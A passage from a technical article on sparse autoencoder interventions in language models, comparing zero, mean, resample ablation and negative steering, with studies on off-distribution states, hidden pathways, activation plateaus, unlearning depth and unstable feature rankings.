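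*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French. The model could still understand French, and its MMLU score stayed intact. A test of its French writing alone would have suggested that it had lost the language. The paper concludes that interventions of this kind bias what a model says without changing what it knows. Its abstract describes the edit as "ablating (suppressing)" the feature and doesn't give the replacement value. The value matters because if zero was enough, the feature normally helps the model produce French, whereas a large negative value could have blocked French by other means.

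The measured effect of a clamp can also depend on the test. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on BBC news articles and then applied their method with 20 features clamped to −500. The model's score on questions about the articles fell by 98.5%, but its score for continuing the articles word for word fell by only 44%. For the Harry Potter books, the reductions were 95% and 45%.

Retraining can also reveal knowledge that an edit has only hidden. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-bio questions. The RMU model recovered quickly and eventually outperformed the original model given the same training. With the clamp applied to the original model, accuracy rose slowly. When they used the clamp only during training, accuracy stayed near chance for about six rounds and then recovered. When they used it both during and after training, the resistance lasted through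 the seventh round. These tests measure how well each method resists an attack. Since the training data contained the answers, a recovery could reflect new learning as well as the return of old knowledge.

Other methods use sparse features to decide how to change the weights. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses them to guide weight updates so that the model's activations on the unwanted subject move into an irrelevant subspace. *CRISP* (2025) fine-tunes the model until selected features stay inactive on the unwanted text, while preserving their activations on harmless text. It sets no negative value because its target is an inactive feature. Zero ablation gives the feature the same activation but leaves the rest of the state unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change everything that normally activates the feature.

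Changing the weights still doesn't guarantee deletion. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. It used an SAE to find features specific to the class that a model was supposed to have forgotten, then steered those features while the model ran. Most of the models recognised the class again at a high rate, so their intermediate layers must still have held the information.

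## When an unnatural state misleads

A common objection to negative steering is that it puts the model in an off-distribution state, one it never reaches on ordinary inputs. This could mean that the feature's activation is never negative, that the state's component along the feature's decoder direction d is never this low, or that the features never occur in this combination. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the first is true of every feature in an ordinary dictionary.

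The encoder rules out negative activations, but the model's own states may still extend a long way in the direction of −d.

To find out whether negative steering pushes the projection x · d outside its usual range, an experimenter has to measure that projection on ordinary text. In an earlier example, a factor of −5 moved it from 6 to −18. If ordinary text gives values from −30 to 10, then −18 is within the usual range. Values far below zero do occur, at least for encoder rows. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* reports that the average state at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B has a strongly negative dot product with the encoder row of feature 4888. The SAE offsets this with a bias of 86.2, which keeps the feature's activation near zero on ordinary text. An all-zero state would give the feature an activation of 89, so a projection of zero would be abnormal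 for this feature. But an edit moves the state along the decoder direction, so the experimenter has to measure the projection onto that direction separately.

A combination of feature values may be new even when each value is ordinary. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested such combinations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took states from an early layer of GPT-2 small and reassigned their activation values to other features that are active about equally often. They then moved ordinary states towards these synthetic ones and recorded the distance at which the model's final layer changed fastest. The average distance was 24.8, compared with 20.6 when the target was another ordinary state and 26.2 when it was a random point with the same mean and covariance. Choosing features that also reproduced some of the angles between the original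 ones reduced the distance to 21.7. Realistic values alone were therefore not enough to make a state behave like a real one.

### How zero, mean and resample ablation can leave the distribution

Suppose a feature for basketball players is never active without a feature for athletes. Setting the athlete feature to zero while the basketball feature is active creates a combination that no text produces, and so does setting it to a mean of 0.1 if its activation threshold is 1. Resampling uses a value that the feature has taken, but on a different input from the rest of the state.

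Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such swaps can leave the natural region. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

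Resampling can produce an unnatural state even when each coordinate has an ordinary value. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues show that the only convex regions such swaps can never leave are axis-aligned boxes. For a ball of radius r in n dimensions, taking each coordinate from a separate donor can produce a point at distance r√n from the centre, which is a reason to be wary of resampling many features independently.

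Zero, mean and resample ablation all keep each feature's activation between zero and its highest natural value. If each feature is given its own axis, these ranges form a box. Most of the box is empty because few combinations of activations occur in real text, so a state inside it can still be unnatural. Negative steering goes further by moving the activations outside the box, and there is no limit to how far a more negative factor can move them. Large positive factors also move them outside it, and Grant and colleagues note that published experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15.

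The researchers measured how far edited states diverged from natural ones in Llama-family models. They tested three methods, but not negative steering. One method added the difference between two average states, one replaced a state with its SAE reconstruction, and one swapped learned directions between inputs. They used the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. The SAE test changed no features, so reconstruction error alone was enough to cause a measurable divergence.

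### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A divergent state doesn't necessarily invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation in question. For a function ψ, such as all the layers after the edit, this means that adding the divergence v has no effect on any of the states x under consideration:

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

Suppose the later layers respond only to whether a value is positive. Replacing 5 with 0.5 may create a combination of values that never otherwise occurs, but the output stays the same.

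Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states in that context but affects the output after the edit. Editing only one of two features that normally cancel each other can also change the output by a route the model doesn't use. Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out before the output doesn't undermine a claim about the output, but it may invalidate a claim about a layer between the edit and the output.

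A small synthetic network shows how a hidden pathway can appear to confirm a hypothesis. Its input is a state with four coordinates, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural states. To test whether the difference between the classes controls the decision, an experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to each B state.

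| State | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states now count as class A, which seems to support the hypothesis, but B1 changes class only because the edit switches on unit 3, which is off for every natural state. Unit 3 switches on because h₄ has fallen to −0.5, and h₄ is always 0 or 1 in natural states. If h₄ had stopped at zero, unit 3 would have stayed off and B1 would have remained in class B. B2 changes class through unit 1, which natural A states also use.

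Grant and colleagues propose projecting the edited state onto the region between the natural A states, and point out that B1 then no longer changes class. However, the projected state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2. The network doesn't assign even that average to class A. The same projection would undo the change to B2, which went through an ordinary unit. In this example, looking at the activity of individual units is a more reliable way to identify the hidden pathway than using the projection.

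A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context value v₄ contributes to a third class, C. The network classifies the edited B1 as A when v₄ is below 0.75 and as C when v₄ is above it. At v₄ = 0.9, it would classify none of the natural states as C. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low v₄ would miss the change to C, and no one can test every context.

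Steering can also produce behaviour that researchers don't see in a large model's ordinary responses. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) boosted features unrelated to the prompt in Llama-3.3-70B. In 7.4% of responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. They found no such restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. But the unsteered model did restart 7–13.5% of the time when they gave it an answer that had already gone off topic, so the mechanism isn't wholly unnatural. The restarts seem to be largely a reaction to the off-topic text, so researchers can learn little from them about the boosted feature.

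### Keeping edited states closer to natural ones

Grant and colleagues use a training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, as a partial remedy. It applies to methods that learn which directions in the state carry a variable by swapping values along those directions. For each swap, the researchers average natural states that already have the intended combination of values. The penalty grows with the distance and angle between the edited state and this average.

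In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence tended to go with better performance on classes held out of training.

The researchers say that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. The penalty also needs labelled natural examples and an intervention with learnable parameters. Negative steering has no such parameters, because the dictionary fixes the direction and the experimenter picks the factor. The closest equivalent is probably to take the feature's new value from a matched prompt, but then the value is no longer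 negative.

### How outputs respond to the size of an edit

Experiments since 2024 suggest that outputs often don't change in proportion to the size of an edit. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated states from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random state with a realistic mean and covariance, the output began to change immediately. They called the region of little change around a real state an activation plateau.

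*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports finding regions with sharp boundaries. Small changes within a region have little effect on the output, but a small step across a boundary can change it a great deal. The boundaries become sharper with training and in larger models.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced this behaviour to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter, and their edges sharper, with each additional layer between the edit and the measurement.

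Plateaus could explain why the answer in the unlearning experiments switched abruptly as feature 9163 became more negative. Setting the feature to zero may have left the state on its original plateau, while setting it to −20 moved the state onto another. If so, the feature may be relevant despite the failure at zero, but the success at −20 doesn't prove that it was responsible, because a large enough edit in some other direction might also have moved the state off its original plateau.

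In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe the plateaus as basins towards which the model's layers pull nearby states. They rotated states from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how much each state's length grew over the following layers. At the best layer in each model, ranking states by this growth alone placed a natural state above a synthetic one with the same mean and covariance 96.5% to 99.7% of the time. As synthetic states passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural states, which suggests that the model was correcting them.

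Because of this correction, fluent output is weak evidence that an edit was natural. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues edited only the state at the first token of the response to "Why is the sky blue?", moving it into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the states at later tokens also fell in that basin.

An edit can also overshoot a basin. When Llama 3.1 was steered from English to Chinese, the best fixed strength left 8.2% of next tokens non-Chinese on text from a new source. Choosing a strength for each state that moved it into the neighbouring basin reduced this to 6.6%. Negative factors and clamps have the same weakness as a fixed strength because they don't depend on where the nearest boundary is.

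### Whether feature directions are special

If models were much more sensitive to feature directions than to other directions, a strong response to an edit along −d would be less surprising. Heimersheim and Mendel found that states were more sensitive to movement towards another real state than towards a random one. They later lost confidence in that comparison because Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built a better set of random directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Against this baseline, the effects of SAE reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormally large. Individual SAE directions had more or less effect than the baseline, depending on the type of SAE and how many of its features were active. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) supports the original finding for very small edits. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the gradient was larger along differences between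 real states than along random directions, including those with a realistic covariance.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (June 2026) compared single directions with mixtures of two. They measured how far they had to rotate a state before a late layer changed by a set amount, and fitted an exponent p to the results. When p = 2, a mixture changes the late layer as easily as either direction alone, after allowing for the model's sensitivity to each. When p is above 2, the model is more sensitive to the single directions than to their mixtures.

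The average exponent was 2.28 for SAE decoder directions in Gemma-2-9B and 2.42 for directions computed from contrasting prompts. For random directions it was 2.03. The prompt-based result held in five other models. The difference is consistent but modest. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs an edit larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2.28, this is only about 4%. The true figure may be higher, because in a toy model the exponent fell when the tested directions didn't quite match the real features. The experiment also combined directions only with positive weights, so it doesn't show whether −d is as special as d.

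### Checks on a negative-steering result

To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the output, an experimenter can add random vectors of equal length at the same tokens. For the example feature, a factor of −5 moves the activation from 4 to −20, so the random vectors should have length 24. Heimersheim and Mendel found that models respond much less to directions drawn uniformly at random than to those with a realistic covariance, so a feature could have a larger effect than uniform vectors even if its direction isn't special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a stricter control, averaging the differences between randomly paired real states. They also found that sensitivity varied up to about 70-fold between directions, so the comparison needs many of them. If the feature's direction has an unusually large effect even then, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation.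 A hidden pathway could still be responding specifically to −d, and the outcome can differ between models, as the random-decoder control in the unlearning experiments showed.

Multiplying other active features by the same negative factor tests whether reversing any active feature on that prompt would have changed the answer. These directions are more realistic than random ones, but the same factor moves the state less when a feature is only weakly active, so the experimenter should repeat the test with changes of equal length. If only the chosen feature changes the answer, the effect is specific to it, though it may still depend on an unnatural state. If several features change the answer, the chosen one may still have a real role, because they may all contribute. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar control when they set 26 features associated with self-correction to zero. Restarts fell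 by 25%, while setting random features to zero didn't reduce them.

Loss on unrelated text can reveal broad damage, but, as in the unlearning experiments, a low loss may mean only that the edit rarely took effect. Applying the same vector to every token is a harsher test. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, add that a model may keep its benchmark score because the feature has little influence on anything. When they reversed a feature labelled "references to coffee" at 19 times its activation, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", because the feature responded to the letters "coff". A test on most unrelated text would miss this side effect.

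Comparing the edited state's projection on d with the range found in natural states directly tests the objection's premise that the edited state is unnatural. The range should come from the same layer and, if possible, from similar prompts, because a value that is normal in one context can be impossible in another. A projection outside the range shows that the state has diverged, but not that the divergence affected the answer. Even when the projection is within range, the state's combination of features may still be unnatural. Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish synthetic states from natural ones even when the mean and covariance matched, so one ordinary projection is weak evidence that a state is natural.

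Finally, the experimenter can count the later features that are off both in the original run and when the edited feature is set to zero, but switch on at the negative value. These are candidates for a hidden pathway. The count needs a baseline, because Janiak and colleagues found that moving between two ordinary prompts can flip hundreds or thousands of a model's internal gates. Shinkle and Heimersheim saw the number of flips jump at the edge of a plateau, so a high count may mean only that the state crossed into another natural region. Some newly active features may also be artefacts of the dictionary. In the Gemma SAE described above, features 14004 and 3517 have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting one can make the other look active.

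A more informative test is to repeat the edit while holding the newly active features at zero. If the output no longer changes, the effect depended on those features. In the synthetic network, holding unit 3 at zero would return the edited B1 to class B. If the output still changes, the newly active features weren't necessary, but the effect may depend on the error term or on already active features at unusual strengths.

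## Experiments that changed the replacement value

Researchers often rank features by how much the model's loss rises when they replace each one, then study the top features. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan found that the replacement value can largely determine which features rank highest. They trained five SAEs on the same activations from the middle of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They then ranked the features of one SAE and looked for its top 50 in the other four. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature there.

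Among the 50 features ranked highest by zero ablation, only 5.5% recurred, compared with 46.6% across the whole dictionary. The rate for the top 50 was 4.0% under both mean ablation and marginal resampling, which draws the new value from any token. It was 83.0% under support-preserving resampling, which replaces positive activations only with other positive ones, and 87.0% when those positive values came from similar positions in the text.

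In an average comparison, about 2 of the top 50 features recur under marginal resampling and about 42 under support-preserving resampling. The two lists of top features must therefore be very different, with at most about 10 features in common (2 that recur and 8 that don't).

Other models show the same effect to different degrees. The table gives the percentage of features that recur.

| Model | All features | Top 50, zero | Top 50, mean | Top 50, marginal | Top 50, support-preserving | Top 50, position-stratified |
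|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

The resampling tests on the four larger models covered only part of each dictionary, mostly features that ranked highly on other measures, so the table is less complete for those models than for GPT-2.

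Zero ablation, mean ablation and marginal resampling mostly give similar rates, as expected for features that are usually off. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, perhaps because some of its features are active almost only on the beginning-of-text token. Marginal resampling occasionally copies those activations onto ordinary tokens, which zero ablation never does.

### Features that cancel one another

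The features that fail to recur mostly help reconstruct a single direction in the model's state. Language models produce massive activations on a few tokens, with values far larger than elsewhere. These activations make other tokens attend to those few. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the values are so large that one direction, the first principal component, accounts for 97% of the variance.

An SAE can rebuild this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features that point mostly elsewhere and cancel out. Suppose the state contains 10 units of the direction v, and u is a direction at right angles to v. Two features could have these decoder directions:

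d₁ = 0.2v + 0.98u

d₂ = 0.2v − 0.98u

If both have an activation of 25, their sum is 10v, because the contributions along u cancel. Changing the first feature alone upsets this balance:

| New activation of the first feature | Amount along v | Amount along u |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (unchanged) | 10 | 0 |
| 24 | 9.8 | −0.98 |
| 0 | 5 | −24.5 |
| −25 (a factor of −1) | 0 | −49 |
| −125 (a factor of −5) | −20 | −147 |
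| 0, with the second feature also at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation therefore adds a large vector along u to a state that had no component along u. The resulting damage may have little to do with what the feature represents. A second SAE could reconstruct v equally well using another direction in place of u. Its features would then have a cosine of only 0.04 with those of the first SAE, so they wouldn't count as recurring.

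Support-preserving resampling does less damage if the new value is close to the old one, as in the row for 24. Massive activations can be largely independent of the input, so another positive value of the same feature is often similar. A value from a similar position is probably even closer, which would explain why position-stratified resampling gives the highest rates.

Delisle and Tan tested whether lost cancellation causes the damage. They split the contribution of each top-50 feature into a part along the first principal component and a part perpendicular to it. Removing only the perpendicular part reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 71–107% across all nine models in this test. In GPT-2, removing whole features one at a time raised the loss by a total of 4.83 nats per prediction. Removing only the perpendicular parts raised it by 4.71,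 and removing only the parts along the component raised it by 0.06.

Removing all 50 features of the Qwen model at once reversed the pattern. Removing the parts along the component together raised the loss by 4.43 nats, compared with a total of 0.28 when they were removed one at a time. Removing the parts at right angles together raised it by only 1.98, compared with 5.07 separately. Cancellation predicts this, because removing the whole group leaves much less uncancelled.

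To prevent the problem, the researchers trained SAEs on states without the first principal component and added it back afterwards. With these SAEs, the top-50 recurrence rates in GPT-2 ranged only from 71.5% under mean ablation to 89.0% under position-stratified resampling. Most of the disagreement between replacement values had therefore come from the features that rebuild this component. Penalising the size of activations during training also raised the rate under zero ablation, from 6.4% to 94.9%. In the example above, the cancelling pair needs activations that add up to 50, while a single feature along v needs only 10, so the penalty favours the single feature.

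A high recurrence rate doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because support-preserving resampling can miss a feature that matters only by being on or off. But another experiment suggests that the original zero-ablation rankings were poor guides to which features to edit. The researchers tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by replacing the activations of five of the top 50 features. An edit succeeded only if it switched the preference when the subject of the sentence changed and had no effect when only another noun changed. With the original rankings, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After the researchers excluded features aligned with the first principal component, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

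Zero ablation produced an abnormal state here because the feature's partner stayed on, even though zero is a normal value for any single feature. A negative multiple would make the state more abnormal. In the example, a factor of −5 leaves a component along u six times as large as the one zero ablation leaves.

### The mean part and the covariance part

Zero and mean ablation can also disagree about features that cancel nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive a formula that shows how. Let a be a feature's activation on a prompt, and let g be the output's sensitivity, the change in the output for each unit of the decoder direction added to the state. If the output responds in proportion to the edit, zero ablation changes it by −a × g. The average over many prompts is

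effect of zero ablation = −mean(a) × mean(g) − cov(a, g)

For a feature active at several token positions, these terms add up over the positions. The first term, the mean part, depends on the feature's average activation and the output's average sensitivity to it. The second, the covariance part, depends on whether the feature is more active on prompts where the output is more sensitive to it.

Mean ablation sets the activation to a fixed reference value r, so the average becomes

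effect of mean ablation = (r − mean(a)) × mean(g) − cov(a, g)

The covariance part is the same as before. If r is the feature's average over the same prompts, the mean part disappears.

Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation can change how features rank. Suppose feature X has an activation of 10 on one prompt in five and is off on the others, and the output's sensitivity to it is 0.5 where it is active and zero elsewhere. Zero ablation of X lowers the output by 1 on average, of which 0.2 is the product of mean activation and mean sensitivity, and 0.8 is the covariance between activation and sensitivity. Feature Y has an activation of 10 on every prompt and a constant sensitivity of 0.1. Zero ablation of Y also lowers the output by 1, but the covariance is zero. The two features therefore tie under zero ablation, while under mean ablation X has an effect of 0.8 and Y has none.

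The two rankings should differ mainly when the researcher takes the average over a narrow task on which the feature is often active.

The same reasoning applies to the other replacement values. Replacing the activation with values drawn at random from the same prompts has the same average effect as mean ablation. Multiplying the activation by a factor M gives (1 − M) times the effect of zero ablation, so any negative factor should produce exactly the same feature ranking as zero ablation. Clamping a feature to −c on every token adds −c × mean(g) to the effect of zero ablation, so as c grows, the ranking depends more on the output's average sensitivity and less on the feature's activations.

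Guo and colleagues measured the mean and covariance parts for features of four models on tasks such as naming a country's capital or language. Under zero ablation, the covariance part was larger than the mean part in 52% of estimates for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma-2-2B, 39% for Gemma-2-9B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to the mean part reversed the sign of the predicted effect in 4–26% of cases. A researcher who used only average activation and average sensitivity would often get the size of an effect wrong, and sometimes its direction.

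All these predictions assume a proportional response. This assumption worked fairly well for zero ablation. When Guo and colleagues predicted the effect from the gradient on each prompt, they got the sign right in 91–97% of the cases where there was any effect.

The gradient was much less reliable at identifying the most influential feature for large edits. In 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers pushed features equally far in the positive and negative directions and looked for the one with the largest response per unit. The gradient identified that feature in all 28 cases when they pushed each feature by one standard deviation of its typical variation, in 16 when they pushed it by its highest recorded activation, and in 5 when they pushed it five times that far. Random guessing would average 3.3. So the most important feature is often different for small and large edits, and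 a ranking at −5 could differ considerably from one at zero.

Guo and colleagues also studied the scores researchers use to find features, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's answer. They prove that such scores can't in general determine an intervention's effect. Two models could give identical outputs on every natural prompt but respond differently to an edit in a direction in which their states never vary on those prompts. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the highest-scoring feature to zero raised this only to 0.353. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large.

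### Whether ablation avoids the choice of strength

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares how zeroing features changes a network's output, whereas Delisle and Tan's recurrence rates compare only decoder directions. Li trained SAEs with different seeds on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors, and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another SAE. Li then zeroed the feature and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from zeroing the original feature.

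Of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12% passed at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP. At layer 11 of DINOv2, with a dictionary half the size, 70% passed. When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the passes aren't due to chance. But similar directions didn't always mean similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. So some of the features that Delisle and Tan count as recurring may have different effects in different SAEs.

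Li used ablation because it "has no strength to tune", which matters for a test of agreement. Suppose the matched feature changes the output in the same direction as the original feature but only 40% as much. The relative squared error is 0.6² = 0.36, so the pair fails. If the experimenter could scale each feature's edit separately, making the matched feature's edit 2.5 times as large might turn this failure into a perfect match.

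However, any rule fixed in advance, such as multiplying every feature by −1, would give the same protection. Zero ablation also edits some features more strongly than others, since it moves the state 20 times as far for an activation of 10 as for one of 0.5. The GPT-2 rankings show that zero is still a choice of value.

Multiplying both features of a pair by the same factor would scale both edits equally and leave the relative error at the edited layer unchanged, so any change in the pass rate would have to come from later layers. Li found one pair for which later layers made a difference under zero ablation. Its relative error was 0.178 at the edited layer, within the limit of 0.25, but 0.451 at the output.

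Li cites *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that comparisons depend on how researchers set an edit's strength. The researchers edited a fixed group of 12 features in Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from a matched sentence, to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". They took these activations either from the SAE's encoder or from an alternative calculation that uses the same decoder directions and reconstructs the model's state at least as well. The two methods produced edits of different sizes, so the researchers rescaled the edits from the alternative calculation to match those from the encoder.

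The encoder's version switched the answer on 175 of 304 inputs. When the researchers gave the second version the same total length, it switched the answer on 164 of those 175 inputs and on one other. When they instead matched how much the edits changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens, the two versions agreed on every input.

However, on 24 inputs that tested the choice between "himself" and "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, matching the length of the edit separately at each token gave closer agreement than matching the change in probabilities. The average difference in effect was 0.012 logits with per-token length matching, 0.047 with matched probabilities and 0.085 with matched total length. Matching probabilities also relies on the outputs that the experiment is meant to measure, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic.

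Whether edits are equally strong matters most when the replacement values are large clamps, which move the state almost as far for a weakly active feature as for a strongly active one. The feature with the larger total effect may have the smaller effect per unit, so the ranking of features depends on which measure the researcher reports. Multiplying activations by a common negative factor avoids this problem because every edit grows by the same proportion.

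### Earlier work on circuits

Researchers who study circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, had already found that results depend on the replacement. They usually measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reported in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method could greatly change faithfulness scores, and concluded that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choice of method.

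"Sparse Feature Circuits" (Marks et al.) selected features by the effect of replacing their activations with zero or with their values on a contrasting prompt, but tested the finished circuit by replacing the features outside it with their averages. A feature could therefore matter during selection but make little difference to the circuit's score. If its activation is nearly the same on every prompt in the task, replacing it with its average changes little.

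Li and Janson's optimal ablation, also from 2024, replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. It would probably not solve the problem of cancelling features, because the best constant for a feature that is usually off is likely to be close to zero.

Repeating an experiment with a second replacement has since become more common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation to test whether circuits are necessary for a task and specific to it. Because zero is an arbitrary value for a model's components, the paper repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, taking the averages from altered versions of the task's prompts. Delisle and Tan go further and compare five replacements on individual sparse features, but none of them is negative.

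### The missing comparison with negative multiples

Searches of arXiv found no study that directly compares zero ablation, mean ablation, resample ablation and negative multiples on the same features and prompts. Farrell and colleagues tested values from 0 to −200, but only for one feature on one question, and they did not test mean or resample ablation.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, multiplies a chosen set of features by a single coefficient, which can be zero or negative. This makes it easy to run the same experiment at several values, but a multiplier can't reproduce mean or resample ablation because they replace a feature's activation with a value that doesn't depend on it.

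Other researchers have chosen negative values by argument instead of comparing them with ablation. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, steers the model's state in both the positive and negative direction of each feature. It argues that ablation understates a feature's role because the model can recover the same information from other tokens, which have their own features. It acknowledges that steering is off-distribution and that the steering strength, which is based on the feature's highest activation, is a convention chosen to keep the text readable.

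As with duplicate features, the argument about other tokens doesn't by itself require a negative value, since an experimenter could set all the features involved to zero. Comparing the result with that of using a negative multiple of a single feature would show whether the two methods reveal the same role.

Delisle and Tan compared five replacements and have published their code and SAEs, so other researchers could also test factors of −1 and −5. If the model responded in proportion to the change in a feature's activation, the features would rank the same at either factor as at zero. In GPT-2, the cancelling features should stay near the top regardless, because a negative factor leaves more of their contributions uncancelled.

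## One test, three mechanisms

There is no published comparison of all the replacement values on the same features, but the three small invented circuits below can show how the results would differ when the mechanism is known. In each circuit, a source feature S has an activation of 4, and the model answers "X" whenever the margin (the logit of X minus the logit of its nearest rival) is positive.

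Circuit A, a sole cause: T = ReLU(S), margin = T − 0.5

Circuit B, twin causes: T = ReLU(S₁ + S₂ − 3), margin = T − 0.5

Circuit C, an artefact: O = ReLU(−S − 3), margin = 2 − 3 × O

In circuit A, only S activates T, and only T supports X. In circuit B, S₁ and S₂ both have an activation of 4, and either is enough to keep T on. In circuit C, other parts of the model supply the margin of 2, and S contributes nothing. Feature O opposes X, but it switches on only if S falls below −3, which never happens in normal operation.

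The table gives the margin for each new value of S (or S₁ in circuit B). For the last row, suppose that circuit C also has a feature that resembles S but has no connection to O or the output.

| New value | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 5 (support-preserving resample) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 (mean) | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
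| −4 (M = −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −20 (M = −5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −49 |
| 0 for both similar features | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

All three circuits lose X at M = −1. Setting the feature to zero distinguishes circuit A, which loses X, from circuits B and C, which both keep it. The feature is a real cause of X in circuit B, where a similar feature can also produce X, but it has no role in circuit C. Setting both similar features to zero separates these two circuits, because circuit B then loses X and circuit C keeps it.

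Zero ablation lowers the margin by 4 in circuit B and not at all in circuit C, which hints that their mechanisms differ. But the margin can fail to reveal a cause when a second cause has the same effect. Suppose that T in circuit B were the sum S₁ + S₂, limited to between 0 and 4. Setting S₁ to zero would then leave the margin unchanged at 3.5, while M = −1 would lower it to −0.5. A test that only set S₁ to zero could not distinguish this circuit from circuit C.

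### Whether a feature is necessary

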